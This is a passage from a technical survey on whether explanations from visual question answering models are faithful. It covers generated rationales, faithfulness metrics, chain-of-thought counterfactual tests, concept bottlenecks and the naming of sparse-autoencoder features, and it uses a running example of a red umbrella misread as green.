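A system can also assemble a rationale from existing phrases. Ghosh, Burachas and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, used images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around parts of each picture and described them. For a given question and answer, their system scores each description D with box R:

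score(D) = attention in R × language-model score of D × √length of D ÷ log(area of R)

The attention comes from the VQA model. The language model estimates how likely the description is given the question and answer. The last two terms favour longer descriptions and tighter boxes. The system puts "The picture shows:" in front of the winning description. For the answer "tennis" to "What is this game?", the top results included "a tennis player hitting a ball", and the fifth was "a blue and white tennis shoe".

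Suppose people have described two boxes in the umbrella photograph as "a small red umbrella" and "a wide green lawn". The umbrella's box covers 1,600 pixels and contains 0.61 of the attention. The lawn's box covers 27,000 pixels and contains 0.83 of the attention because it also encloses the umbrella. Suppose the language-model scores are 0.4 for the umbrella description and 0.2 for the lawn description. With four words in each description and natural logarithms, the umbrella scores 0.066 and the lawn 0.033, so the system would explain the answer "green" with "The picture shows: a small red umbrella".

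That sentence would alert a user to the mistake because it contradicts the answer. But a human annotator supplied the word "red", and the VQA model never received the description. The sentence also omits the lawn because it was built from the attention weights, which were highest over the umbrella. Attention weights are limited evidence of what caused an answer, so a rationale built on them is too.

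Ghosh and colleagues tested whether attention improved the explanations. Four members of their research group rated nearly 2,000 explanations for about 220 questions without knowing which method had produced them. The version with attention scored better in 52% of cases, worse in 28% and the same in 20%. The raters judged relevance, so the result shows that attention helps select sensible descriptions, but not whether those descriptions match what the model used.

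### Tying the text to the objects behind the answer

In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2018) first trained a VQA model to answer questions, then froze it and trained a separate generator to write the rationales. The VQA model attends to up to 80 segmented objects, and the generator writes each rationale from the features that the VQA model attended to.

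They used Grad-CAM to compute two lists of numbers, with one number per object in each. The first list estimates how much each object contributed to the answer's raw score, and the second how much it contributed to the log-probability of the reason. Their faithfulness score is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

S = cos( g(answer), g(reason) )

A score of 1 means that the same objects contributed in the same proportions, and 0 means that the contributions are unrelated. Wu and Mooney dropped human reasons that scored below 0.3, and they added 1 − S to the loss so that the generator would learn to rely on the same objects as the answer. In their surfing example, the VQA model had relied mainly on the surfer, so they kept a reason that focused on the surfer and rejected one that focused on the waves.

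About 30% of the human reasons in the training set could not be traced to the objects behind the model's answer. This suggests that ordinary training on VQA-X teaches a generator to give many reasons that the model did not have, even when the model's answer is right. Wu and Mooney acknowledge that some of the 30% may instead arise because the generator failed to connect words with objects.

Their changes raised the average score from 0.38 with randomly selected reasons to 0.45 with filtered ones, and to 0.56 with the extra loss term. This is weak evidence by itself because they trained the generator on the same score. They also used LIME, which blanks out random sets of objects, reruns the model and fits a linear formula to the changes. The match between the objects that were influential according to LIME and those linked to words in the reason rose from 0.60 to 0.71 when LIME could select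 two objects. The improvement is real but moderate, and covers only questions that the model answered correctly.

The score also ignores what the words mean and compares only the objects that influenced them. Suppose the umbrella contributed 0.05 to the answer "green" and the lawn contributed 0.35. The table gives their possible contributions to three reasons.

| Reason | Umbrella's contribution | Lawn's contribution | Score |
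|---|---|---|---|
| "because the umbrella is green", written mainly from the umbrella's features | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| "because it matches the grass" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| "because the umbrella is green", written mainly from the lawn's features | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

The third reason gets the top score although it doesn't mention the lawn. Wu and Mooney's system partly addresses this problem by matching the colours of nouns in the sentence to those of the objects that the generator attended to. A user might then see the word "umbrella" linked to the grass. On average the system links 1.6 words per reason.

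Faithfulness training doesn't make rationales more convincing. Kayser and colleagues later rebuilt several models for e-ViL, a benchmark in which people judge whether an explanation justifies the answer. According to the results Sammani and colleagues reproduce, Wu and Mooney's model scored 63.2 on VQA-X and PJ-X scored 65.4. NLX-GPT, which has no faithfulness term, scored 83.2 in a similar evaluation. Its better language model probably explains much of that lead, so plausibility can rise considerably for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

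### Why overlap with human text cannot measure faithfulness

Researchers usually evaluate generated rationales by comparing them with human ones. BLEU-4 counts how many runs of one to four words in the generated rationale also occur in a human one. METEOR matches single words, including words that share a stem or are synonyms, and takes word order into account. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context.

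All three metrics measure the same thing as the training objective. When the umbrella is green but the lawn caused the answer, a generator that copies the human reason, "because the canopy is green", gets full marks. The faithful reason, "because most of the picture is green", shares four of its seven words with the human one but no run of three or more words, so its BLEU-4 score is zero without smoothing.

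Ayyubi, Tanjim and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Rationales in Visual Question Answering*, proposed overlap with human rationales as a measure of how well a VQA model understands the image, the question and its own answer. They attached a language model to a VQA model and compared training only the language model with training both together. Joint training raised BLEU-1, which measures single-word overlap, from 8.9 to 11.3, and answer accuracy from 69.6% to 70.5%. In 80 of 100 cases, most judges preferred the jointly trained model's rationale. For a picture of military officers, the model with only its language part trained produced "Avon is about to cross the range to save Osiris", while the jointly trained model's rationale mentioned military uniforms.

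Ayyubi and colleagues conclude that joint training improved the model's comprehension. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the generator learned to extract more useful features and the answering process hardly changed. The first version answered nearly as many questions correctly even though its rationales were nonsense, so the quality of a rationale is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

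*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) tested the overlap metrics more directly, using e-UG, a system in which one network answers the question and a second writes the rationale. The second network normally receives the first network's internal features, along with the question and the answer as text. Ambsdorf retrained the system without some of these inputs and scored the rationales on VQA-X.

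| What the writer receives | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features, question and answer | 20.6 | 86.4 |
| Internal features only | 20.7 | 86.0 |
| Question and answer only | 21.6 | 86.6 |
| Answer only | 18.0 | 83.4 |

The writer in the third row has no access to the image or to the network that answered, so its reasons cannot be based on how that network used the image. Yet they score about as well as those in the first two rows, and Ambsdorf considers the differences among the three rows too small to be meaningful. Even a writer that has only the answer gets most of the same score.

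Sammani and colleagues reproduce a comparison with a wider gap, in which a generator that saw only the question and answer scored 18.6 METEOR and e-UG scored 22.1. Access to the image may therefore help a generator match human wording. But PJ-X, which also uses the image, scored only 19.7, so a high score does not show that the image affected the rationale.

Reading the rationales can reveal what the metrics miss. Ambsdorf also used a task in which the model judges whether a sentence fits a picture. For a picture of a rider on a horse and the sentence "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette", the complete system produced the rationale that a person cannot ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time. The rationale generator without access to the picture generated the reason that a person cannot be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time.

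Sammani and colleagues proposed two alternatives that need no human reasons. In the first, a language model predicts the answer from the question and the generated reason. It succeeded for 77.8% of NLX-GPT's reasons on VQA-X and 86.4% of the human ones. This checks whether the reason fits the answer. "Because the umbrella is green" would pass easily, since it contains the answer. In the second, they kept the question fixed, swapped in similar images and measured how alike the resulting reasons were. With five images per question, the average similarity was 0.48 on a scale where 1 means identical. A generator that did not use the image would score 1, so NLX-GPT's reasons do depend on the image, though they could depend on different parts of it than the answer does.

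Many evaluations also discard rationales for wrong answers before scoring. Sammani and colleagues explain that this practice assumes an explanation must be wrong if it justifies a wrong answer. This assumption fails for faithfulness, because a rationale can correctly report why the model made a mistake. If a model called a red umbrella green because most of the picture is green, a rationale that said so would be faithful, but these evaluations would discard it.

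### Tracing the answer and the rationale back to the input

Ambsdorf's main test asks whether the same parts of the input influenced the answer and the rationale. He measured influence with integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope of the output along a path from a blank input x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The averaging reduces the problem plain gradients have when scores level off. Ambsdorf computed one set of influences for the answer and another for the rationale, adding up the values for each word the model generated. He then took the cosine similarity between the two sets, separately for the question's words and for the image, and rescaled it so that 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

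On VQA-X, the complete e-UG system scored 0.64 for the question and 0.52 for the image. The image score corresponds to an average cosine of 0.04, so on average the image regions that influenced the answer were nearly unrelated to those that influenced the rationale. Individual scores varied widely. In one low-scoring case, the model answered "no" to a question about protective gear and gave the reason "he is skateboarding". The answer came mostly from the word "protective" in the question. The image regions around the skateboarder counted slightly against "no" but in favour of the rationale.

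Ambsdorf expected faithfulness to rise when the writer could use only the answering network's features. The text score did rise from 0.52 to 0.65 in the task of matching sentences to pictures, but it fell from 0.64 to 0.49 on VQA-X. The writer that received only the question and answer as text, with no access to the answering network, scored 0.60 on VQA-X, almost as much as the complete system. The two networks may therefore agree on the question's words simply because both rely on the same obvious ones.

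A rationale can also score high while making an unsupported claim. In a snowboarding example, the influences matched almost perfectly, at 0.97 for the image and 0.99 for the question. The rationale mentioned snow, but the influential regions were the snowboarder and the board, and the rest of the scene contributed little. Ambsdorf suggests the model may have written "snow" because snowboards usually appear with it. He considers similar influences necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since two processes can use the same inputs in different ways.

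Ambsdorf added two tests based on deletion. One removes the input features that mattered most to the rationale and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. The other keeps only those features and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Across individual examples, every pairwise correlation among the two tests and the cosine score was below 0.2. The three measures may capture different aspects of faithfulness, as he proposes, but a developer who wants to certify a particular rationale could get a different result from each.

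### Reasons written before the answer

A VLM can write its reason after the answer, as NLX-GPT does, or before it, as a chain of thought. Reversing the order changes the two factors:

p(r, a | v, q) = p(r | v, q) × p(a | v, q, r)

When the model writes the reasoning r before the answer, r appears in the factor that determines the answer, so it can influence the answer, unlike a reason written afterwards. If the model writes "the umbrella is green" and then relies on that sentence, that sentence is part of the cause of its answer.

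The formula doesn't guarantee that the model uses its reasoning, because the second factor also contains the image and the question. The model can get "green" directly from the photograph and ignore what it has written. The procedure in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) shows this. The model first writes an explanation, which in the main version starts with the forced opening "Let's think step by step." A second prompt then asks for the answer alone, with the original question and the explanation still in the model's context, and the researchers compute the probabilities of the possible answers.

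In a stricter design, which Ambsdorf describes for text tasks, one model writes an explanation and a second model chooses the answer from that explanation alone. The second factor becomes p(a | r), so the final answer has to depend on the explanation. This design lowered accuracy by only 0.25 percentage points in one test, but another study, on a dataset with more possible answers, found a significant loss.

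This guarantee doesn't cover how the first model produced the rationale. The first model may have derived "green" from the lawn before writing "the umbrella is green", and the second model would then take the colour from that sentence. The rationale would have caused the final answer, but it wouldn't reveal that the colour came from the lawn.

### Changing the reasoning or the image

An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on a chain of thought by editing the chain. Suppose the VLM has written "the umbrella is green" and gives the answer "green" a probability of 0.9. The experimenter changes the sentence to "the umbrella is red" and keeps the same photograph. If the probability of "green" drops to 0.1, the model was relying on its text. If it only drops to 0.85, the text had little effect on the answer.

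To find out whether a rationale gives the model's real reason, an experimenter has to change the image. In the occlusion example, covering the lawn lowered the probability of "green" far more than covering the umbrella did, so a faithful rationale should mention the lawn. Over many pictures, the experimenter can check whether objects with large effects appear in the rationales more often than objects with small effects. A model could defeat this check by listing everything in view. One prompt in *Counterfactual Tests* addresses this with the instruction "Only mention objects that are relevant for the decision."

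The experimenter can also insert a cue, such as a caption in the corner of the photograph that reads "green". If the caption changes the answer from "red" to "green" and the rationale still mentions only the canopy, the rationale has left out the cause. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) examines whether VLMs acknowledge cues of this kind. The test has an advantage over attribution scores because the experimenter inserted the cause and knows what a faithful rationale would have to include. Its weakness is that a model may correctly report the influence of odd captions but misreport that of ordinary features such as a lawn, or the reverse.

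Some recent work uses "faithfulness" for a different property, whether the reasoning describes the image correctly. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, divide a chain of thought into steps that describe the image and steps that draw inferences. Other VLMs then judge whether each descriptive step matches the image, and the researchers checked these judgements against people's. They report that models can reach correct answers through descriptions that don't fit the image, and can also describe the image correctly and still answer wrongly. Their method detects the faulty descriptions and has the model rewrite them, which lowers the rate of these errors without reducing accuracy.

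Uppaal and colleagues use "visual faithfulness" to mean whether the text is true of the picture. A rationale can be false of the picture and still be faithful to the model. If a VLM registered a red umbrella as green, the sentence "the umbrella is green" is false of the photograph but accurately reports what led to the answer. Correcting the sentence to "the umbrella is red" would improve its visual faithfulness, but if the model still answered "green", the corrected text would be a worse account of the model than the original.

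### A reason that repeats the mistake

All this training encourages reasons like "Because the umbrella is green." Such a reason resembles one a person would give, it fits the answer, and someone who couldn't see the photograph would accept it. A user who can see the photograph learns nothing new from it, because it only repeats the claim in the answer, and it leaves out the lawn.

The sentence is merely incomplete if the model blended the umbrella's colour with its surroundings, because it describes a real intermediate step but omits where that step came from. If the model instead answered from the type of scene, the step never took place and the sentence is unfaithful. The wording is the same in both cases, and recolouring the lawn would not tell them apart. That would take another change to the photograph, such as removing the umbrella.

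## Feature-name lists: where the names come from and what they leave out

A feature-name list such as "grass, umbrella, person" leaves the user to work out how the names relate to the model's answer, whereas a rationale at least offers a reason for the answer. The source of the names determines how close a relation the user can safely assume, but lists from very different sources look the same on a screen.

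If the word "grass" appears in the list for the umbrella photograph, next to the model's answer "green", the claim it supports depends on where the word came from.

| Source of the word "grass" | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An object or scene detector | The detector found grass in the picture | Whether the part of the model that answered used the grass |
| A layer of named concepts that the answer must pass through | The value of "grass" was an input to the calculation that produced "green" | Whether that value carries more information than its name suggests |
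| A name that researchers gave to something inside the model | A part of the model was active that is often active on grass | Whether the name is right, and whether the activity affected the answer |

### Detector outputs ranked by word association

A detector usually finds more things than a user wants to read about, so the system has to choose which to show. Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Explain That?*, scored each object or scene word O for an image-guessing game as follows:

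S(O) = dist(O, A) / p(O | I)

A is the model's answer and I is the image. The numerator is the distance between the two words in Word2Vec, a set of word vectors learned from text, in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. The denominator is the probability, computed by the VQA model's image encoder, that the object or scene is in the image.

Ray and colleagues call S a measure of relevance, but the formula makes sense only if a low score means high relevance. The numerator is small when a word is close in meaning to the answer, and the denominator is large when the detection is confident, so both lower the score. Ranking from the highest score down would fill the list with things unrelated to the answer and probably absent from the picture.

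With invented values for the answer "green", the umbrella photograph gives these scores:

| Word | Distance from "green" | Probability in the image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| lawn | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| umbrella | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| person | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |

The list is therefore "lawn, umbrella, person". The occlusion map also identified the lawn as the cause of the mistake, but the lawn scores highest here only because people write about lawns and greenness in similar contexts. The formula for the score doesn't include the question, the attention weights or the classifier. The list would have been the same even if the model had answered "green" from a language prior and covering the lawn had made no difference.

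The order can also change while the evidence stays the same. Suppose the model answers "red" instead, and the distances from "red" are 0.7 for "umbrella", 0.8 for "lawn" and 0.9 for "person". The scores become 0.78, 1.00 and 1.29, so "umbrella" moves to the top. A user might conclude that the model had based its new answer on the umbrella, even though only the answer word in the formula had changed.

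The probabilities come from the system, so the list can expose a detection error. Ray and colleagues ask the user to judge whether the listed objects are consistent with the picture and the answer. If the list includes "frisbee" and the picture has no frisbee, the image encoder has made a mistake, though that mistake may not explain the answer. They left out the list whenever they showed attention over objects, because the attention map already highlighted the objects. But the two explanations aren't interchangeable, since the map shows weights from the model and the list ranks words by association.

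### Ranked facts in the VQA-Machine

The detector's output becomes stronger evidence if the answering part of the model receives it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *The VQA-Machine*, built a discriminative model that works this way:

1. Separate vision networks extract facts from the image, about 76 on average. Each fact is a triplet, such as (shirt, attribute, red) or (man, hold, umbrella).
2. The model turns each fact into a vector and adds the vision network's confidence in it.
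3. An attention mechanism assigns weights to the facts, the image regions and the words of the question, using each to guide the others.
4. A classifier chooses an answer from the weighted vectors.
5. Simple rules turn the three facts with the highest weights into sentences, such as "The tail is blue", which the system presents as its reasons.

Each sentence in the output states a detected fact in a fixed template, though the result resembles a rationale. The facts are ranked by attention weight, not by their effect on the answer. When asked the time of day in one picture, the model answered "daytime". Its top three facts were that the sky is blue, that the horse is pulling, and that the image contains a road. The blue sky is a sensible reason. The list doesn't show whether the other two influenced the answer in some obscure way or had little effect despite their high weights.

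The full model also has a route around the facts. The classifier adds the blended question vector q̃, image vector ṽ and fact vector f̃ together:

h = tanh( W(q̃ + ṽ + f̃) )

If the image vector alone is enough to produce "green", the system will still display three facts. Wang and colleagues tested versions without the image vector, in which everything the model knows about the picture has to pass through the facts. These are the accuracies on questions from Visual Genome:

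| Facts used | Facts only | Facts and image features |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by vision networks | 35.2% | 37.0% |
| Annotated by people | 38.1% | 39.3% |

Removing the direct route from the picture to the answer lowers accuracy by between one and two percentage points. That seems a small loss in return for knowing that the picture affected the answer only through the facts, although Wang and colleagues used the full model to generate reasons.

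Another check compared the reasons with people's choices on 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly. A person saw the image, the question, the answer and 20 to 40 candidate facts, and picked the fact most related to answering the question. That fact was the model's top choice in 30.1% of cases, among its top three in 54.2% and among its top five in 70.9%. Three facts chosen at random would include it only 8% to 15% of the time, so the attention weights select sensible facts. But this is a test of plausibility, and it excludes wrong answers.

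### Concepts that the answer must pass through

A concept bottleneck makes the facts-only arrangement the basis of the whole model. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such models as predicting human-defined concepts before they make their final prediction, so that people can intervene on the concepts. Applied to VQA, the model has two stages:

ĉ = g(v)

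â = argmax f(a | ĉ, q), over all answers a

The first stage g turns the image v into a list ĉ of concept values. The second stage f scores the answers using only those values and the question q. Attribute-based VQA models have the same structure if their answering part receives predicted attributes, such as "red" or "outdoors", and no other image features.

Suppose a bottleneck model gives the umbrella photograph the values 0.8 for "red umbrella", 0.1 for "green umbrella" and 0.9 for "grass". For this question, suppose the second stage computes its raw scores as

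"green" = 3 × green umbrella + 3 × grass = 0.3 + 2.7 = 3.0

"red" = 3 × red umbrella = 2.4

The model answers "green". The values and weights show that it detected a red umbrella and that the grass outweighed it, which a salience map could not show. Setting "grass" to zero lowers the score for "green" to 0.3 and changes the answer to "red". A bottleneck list is causal by construction in the sense that the answer is a known function of the listed values, so we don't need a separate experiment to establish that "grass" mattered.

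The guarantee applies to the numbers, though, and a number can carry more information than its name. Suppose the first stage has learned to give "red umbrella" a value of 0.80 on lawns and 0.83 on beaches. A reader would take both to mean that the umbrella is probably red. The second stage could use the difference to tell a lawn from a beach even if the list had no entry for "grass", so it would have information about the scene that the names don't show. The facts-only VQA-Machine is open to the same problem because it also passes on the confidence of each detection.

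Restricting the values to 0 and 1 prevents most of this leakage but discards the model's uncertainty. Some leakage remains because an entry such as "picnic blanket" can still indicate grass. An experimenter could test for leakage by changing the lawn without changing the displayed values. If the answer changes, the change to the lawn must have affected it through digits that the display rounds off.

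The first stage of a bottleneck may also fail to detect what its labels describe. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured how well simple classifiers could detect concepts from a pretrained network's features. The median normalised average precision, a score that allows fair comparison between common and rare categories, was 7.6% for a widely used set of concepts and 37.5% for the scene types those concepts are used to explain. For a bird dataset, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

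Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation is suspect when its concepts are harder to detect than the class it explains, since a network is unlikely to recognise a bedroom by its bed if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. "Bathroom", for example, was easier to detect than any of the five concepts most important to its explanation, including "toilet" and "shower". This comparison doesn't refute any particular explanation, because several weak detectors can combine into a strong one, but it does make it less safe to assume that "grass = 0.9" means the model detected grass.

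### Naming units by their overlap with labelled regions

Most VQA models have no bottleneck, so anyone who wants a list of what such a model used has to name parts of it afterwards. Network dissection does this for single units, each of which produces a grid of activations over the image:

1. Run the network on images in which people have outlined and labelled objects, parts and materials, and record the unit's activation at every position.
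2. Set a threshold that only the unit's strongest activations exceed, and mark the areas above it.
3. For each label, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either marked or labelled, adding up over all the images. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, provided it exceeds a minimum, typically 0.04.

Suppose a unit's marked areas cover 1,000 square centimetres across the images. Areas labelled "grass" cover 4,000, and the two overlap on 800, so the IoU is 800 / (1,000 + 4,000 − 800) = 0.19. Areas labelled "umbrella" cover 500 and overlap with the unit's areas on 50, so the IoU is 50 / (1,000 + 500 − 50) = 0.03. The unit gets the name "grass", although a fifth of its strongest activations lie outside the areas labelled "grass".

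A unit's name depends heavily on which labelled images the experimenter uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 units of one scene classifier twice, with two standard datasets, and 60 of them received very different names. One unit was named "pool table" (IoU 0.069) with the first dataset and "horse" (0.171) with the second. Another was named "tent" (0.042) or "bus" (0.279). These overlaps are small. Two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.069 share about 13% of their area.

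Some units may respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether this explained the conflicting names, but found that the name from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other. Whatever the reason, a user who reads "horse" in a list would not know that a different set of labelled photographs would have produced "pool table".

### Naming the features of sparse autoencoders

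Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find parts of a network that have a single meaning. They rest on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units, by assigning each concept to a direction across many units. An SAE takes a vector e from inside the network, for example the one for a patch of the umbrella photograph, and rebuilds it from a large set of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

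ê = b + Σₖ zₖ dₖ

Each zₖ is the strength of one feature, and b is a constant. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on active features:

L = ‖e − ê‖² + λ Σₖ |zₖ|

Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the few strongest features. The SAE might then represent a patch at the edge of the umbrella as 2.1 times feature 310 plus 0.8 times feature 4,072. The SAE doesn't name the features, so someone still has to find out that feature 310 stands for red fabric.

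In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues compared ways of having a VLM write the feature names. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the image encoders of two VLMs, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. In the first method, they showed the VLM the five images that activate a feature most strongly and asked what the images had in common. In the second, called steering, they gave the VLM a blank white image, added the feature's direction to the encoder's internal vectors at every position, and asked the VLM to describe the image. In the third, they steered the feature while showing the five images.

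To test a name, they generated pictures from it and checked whether the feature responded more strongly to them than to random photographs. A score of 0.5 is chance. They also had a segmentation model mark the named thing in real photographs, and computed the IoU with the area where the feature was active. These are the results when the five images had their active areas highlighted:

| Method | Response to generated pictures, Gemma 3 | Response to generated pictures, InternVL3 | IoU, Gemma 3 | IoU, InternVL3 |
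|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 | 0.211 | 0.220 |
| Five strongest images | 0.791 | 0.775 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.203 | 0.203 |

With the best method, a picture of the named thing activated the feature more than a random photograph did in about five of six cases. The overlap in location was much weaker. When Ferrando and colleagues kept the best name for each feature and discarded those that failed minimum standards on both tests, about 5,000 of 7,690 active features remained, leaving about a third without a name that met the standards.

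Some features that respond to backgrounds are wrongly named after animals. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 Gemma 3 features on which steering and the five-image method differed most in IoU. For 125 of them, steering produced a description of a background, while the five highlighted images led to the name of an animal. For one feature, the images led to the name "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of dense branches with dark berries. The overall rate must be lower, because the sample consists of extreme disagreements. But the mistake is relevant to the umbrella, because a feature that responds to grass could be named after something that people often photograph on lawns.

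Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested feature names by using them to predict activations. They divided images into 4 × 4 grids and had one model caption every cell. A language model then inferred what a feature stood for from the captions and the feature's activations on five images. Next, it predicted the feature's activations, cell by cell, on five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

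The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE, image encoder and dataset. Shuffling the captions in one of these setups lowered the score to about zero, so the names carry information. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't necessarily mean the feature is bad, because the captions may have omitted what it responded to. In a small survey, people did the same task for two features, "branches" and "water", and scored 0.51 and 0.63, compared with the language model's 0.66 and 0.88.

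Researchers can also name a feature by matching it to human labels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether such names still fit after the image is changed. They used an image editor to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a solid or a spotted breast, or a scene with and without its umbrella. A feature matched to "umbrella" should switch off when the umbrella is removed. If it stays on, it may be tracking something that often appears with umbrellas.

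A close match between the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and human labels didn't guarantee that the features responded correctly to edits. For one common type of SAE trained on birds, adding features improved the match, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs trained on everyday scenes, the match poorly predicted the response to edits, although on birds the two tended to rise together.

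Klotz and colleagues also describe ways an SAE can divide up concepts differently from people. It may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that a specialised one covers. For example, an "umbrella" feature might not activate on red umbrellas because there is a separate "red umbrella" feature, so the absence of "umbrella" from a list wouldn't show that the model had missed the umbrella.

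### Whether removing a feature changes the answer

All these tests check whether the name fits the feature. To find out whether the feature affected the answer, an experimenter has to remove it and run the model again. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) did this for spatial relations in LLaVA-MORE, an open VLM. They started with SAEs that other researchers had trained on a text-only language model and trained them further on activations from 50,000 visual questions. They then selected, from more than a million features, those that responded to images, had changed direction during the further training, and fired more often on questions about positions such as "left" or "behind".

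Reported ablation studies, which remove features and observe how the model behaves, support the view that a hand-picked group of features takes part in the model's spatial reasoning. Because the studies cover only that group, they don't show that an arbitrary feature in a list influenced a particular answer.

How the SAE is trained also matters. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that an SAE trained from scratch on the same VLM's activations produced no features whose removal had a causal effect on the task. Its top candidates fired on every example in a test of spatial reasoning. Such features could rank near the top of any list sorted by activation, much as an attention sink appears on every attention map.

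A feature name can also reflect the question rather than the picture. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports exploratory experiments on LLaVA-1.5 in which images and text about the same thing activated overlapping features. If "umbrella" appears in a list for "What colour is the umbrella?", the word in the question may have activated that feature. Naghashyar and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only features that stayed active when the prompt contained no spatial words.

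A feature-name list should rank features by the effect of removing them. Suppose the umbrella feature has an activation of 5 and the grass feature an activation of 3, but removing the umbrella feature lowers the probability of "green" by 0.04 and removing the grass feature lowers it by 0.30. Ranking by activation puts "umbrella" first, but only the ranking by effect, which puts "grass" first, supports the claim that the model relied on the grass.

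### What the names leave out

Even an accurate list, ranked by effect, loses information about how things in the picture relate. "Red, green, umbrella, lawn" describes a red umbrella on a green lawn, but also a green umbrella next to a red chair on the same lawn. Triplets preserve some of these relations. The VQA-Machine answered more accurately when given attributes and relations that a list of bare object names would omit. With facts annotated by people and no image features, it scored 34.8% from object names alone, 37.5% with attributes tied to objects added, and 38.1% with relations between objects added as well.

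A list is also limited to names that someone has provided. Wang and colleagues found that their facts-only models did worse than image-based ones on "when" questions, because the annotations rarely cover the time of day. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier's predictions with two sets of labelled images. With one set, the top concepts for an ice-hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With the other, which had no better-fitting labels, they were "plaything" and "road". If a VLM writes the names, the vocabulary is no longer fixed, though Chiaburu and colleagues found that most of the terms their language model produced were generic.

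A feature-name list can also be too long to read through. Network dissection draws on nearly 1,200 labels, and an SAE may have thousands of features. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and showed them photographs with lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants marked which concepts were present, and the system used their marks to calculate which of four scene types the model had predicted. A comparison group saw example images instead of concepts.

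| Explanation | Concepts present that participants recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When asked to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is an upper limit, but that figure comes mainly from stated preferences, since no participant had to work with a longer list. The recognition results suggest a lower limit. Most of the decline in recognition came between 8 and 16 concepts, and participants predicted the model's output no better with 32 concepts than with 8.

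A user can check a short list item by item, which is an advantage over a salience map or a rationale. Deciding whether there is a person in the photograph takes a second and no knowledge of neural networks. If the list comes from a bottleneck, a false item is also a false input to the answer, so finding one helps the user understand how the model went wrong. But the check shows only whether the items are true of the picture. "Lawn", "umbrella" and "person" would all pass, and a user with a list from a detector would still not know which of them, if any, had led the model to answer "green".

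## What each format shows and hides for different kinds of error

A model that answers "green" for a red umbrella may have used the wrong region of the image, misrecognised what was in the right region, relied on a language prior instead of the image, or misread the question. Each of these leads to different mistakes on other photographs. A model can also give a right answer because of an accidental cue, which may lead to a wrong answer on another photograph.

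For each cause, the table compares a faithful version of each format with the usual one. The faithful map is made by occlusion and has a fixed colour scale. The faithful rationale gives the actual cause, and the faithful list ranks features by the effect of removing them. The usual versions are an attention map, a rationale learned from human reasons, and a list of what a detector found. The model answers "green" in every row, but the umbrella is red in the first four rows and green only in the last.

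| Cause of "green" | Faithful map | Faithful rationale | Faithful list | Usual versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong region: the model took a patch of lawn for the umbrella | Bright over the lawn | "Because the grass, mistaken for the umbrella, is green" | "grass" | The map may mark the lawn, but the rationale describes a green umbrella |
| Right region, misrecognised: the model registered shaded red fabric as green | Bright over the umbrella | "Because the shaded fabric looks green" | "umbrella", "green fabric" | The map looks the same as for a correct answer |
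| Language prior: "green" was a common answer to such questions in training | Dark everywhere | "Because questions like this often have the answer green" | No image features | The map still has a brightest region, and the rationale cites visual evidence |
| Misread question: the word "umbrella" had no effect | Bright over the lawn | "Because green is the main colour in the picture" | "grass" | Nothing marks the ignored word |
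| Accidental cue: the lawn led to the right answer | Bright over the lawn | "Because most of the picture is green" | "grass" | The rationale is true of the picture, so nothing looks wrong |

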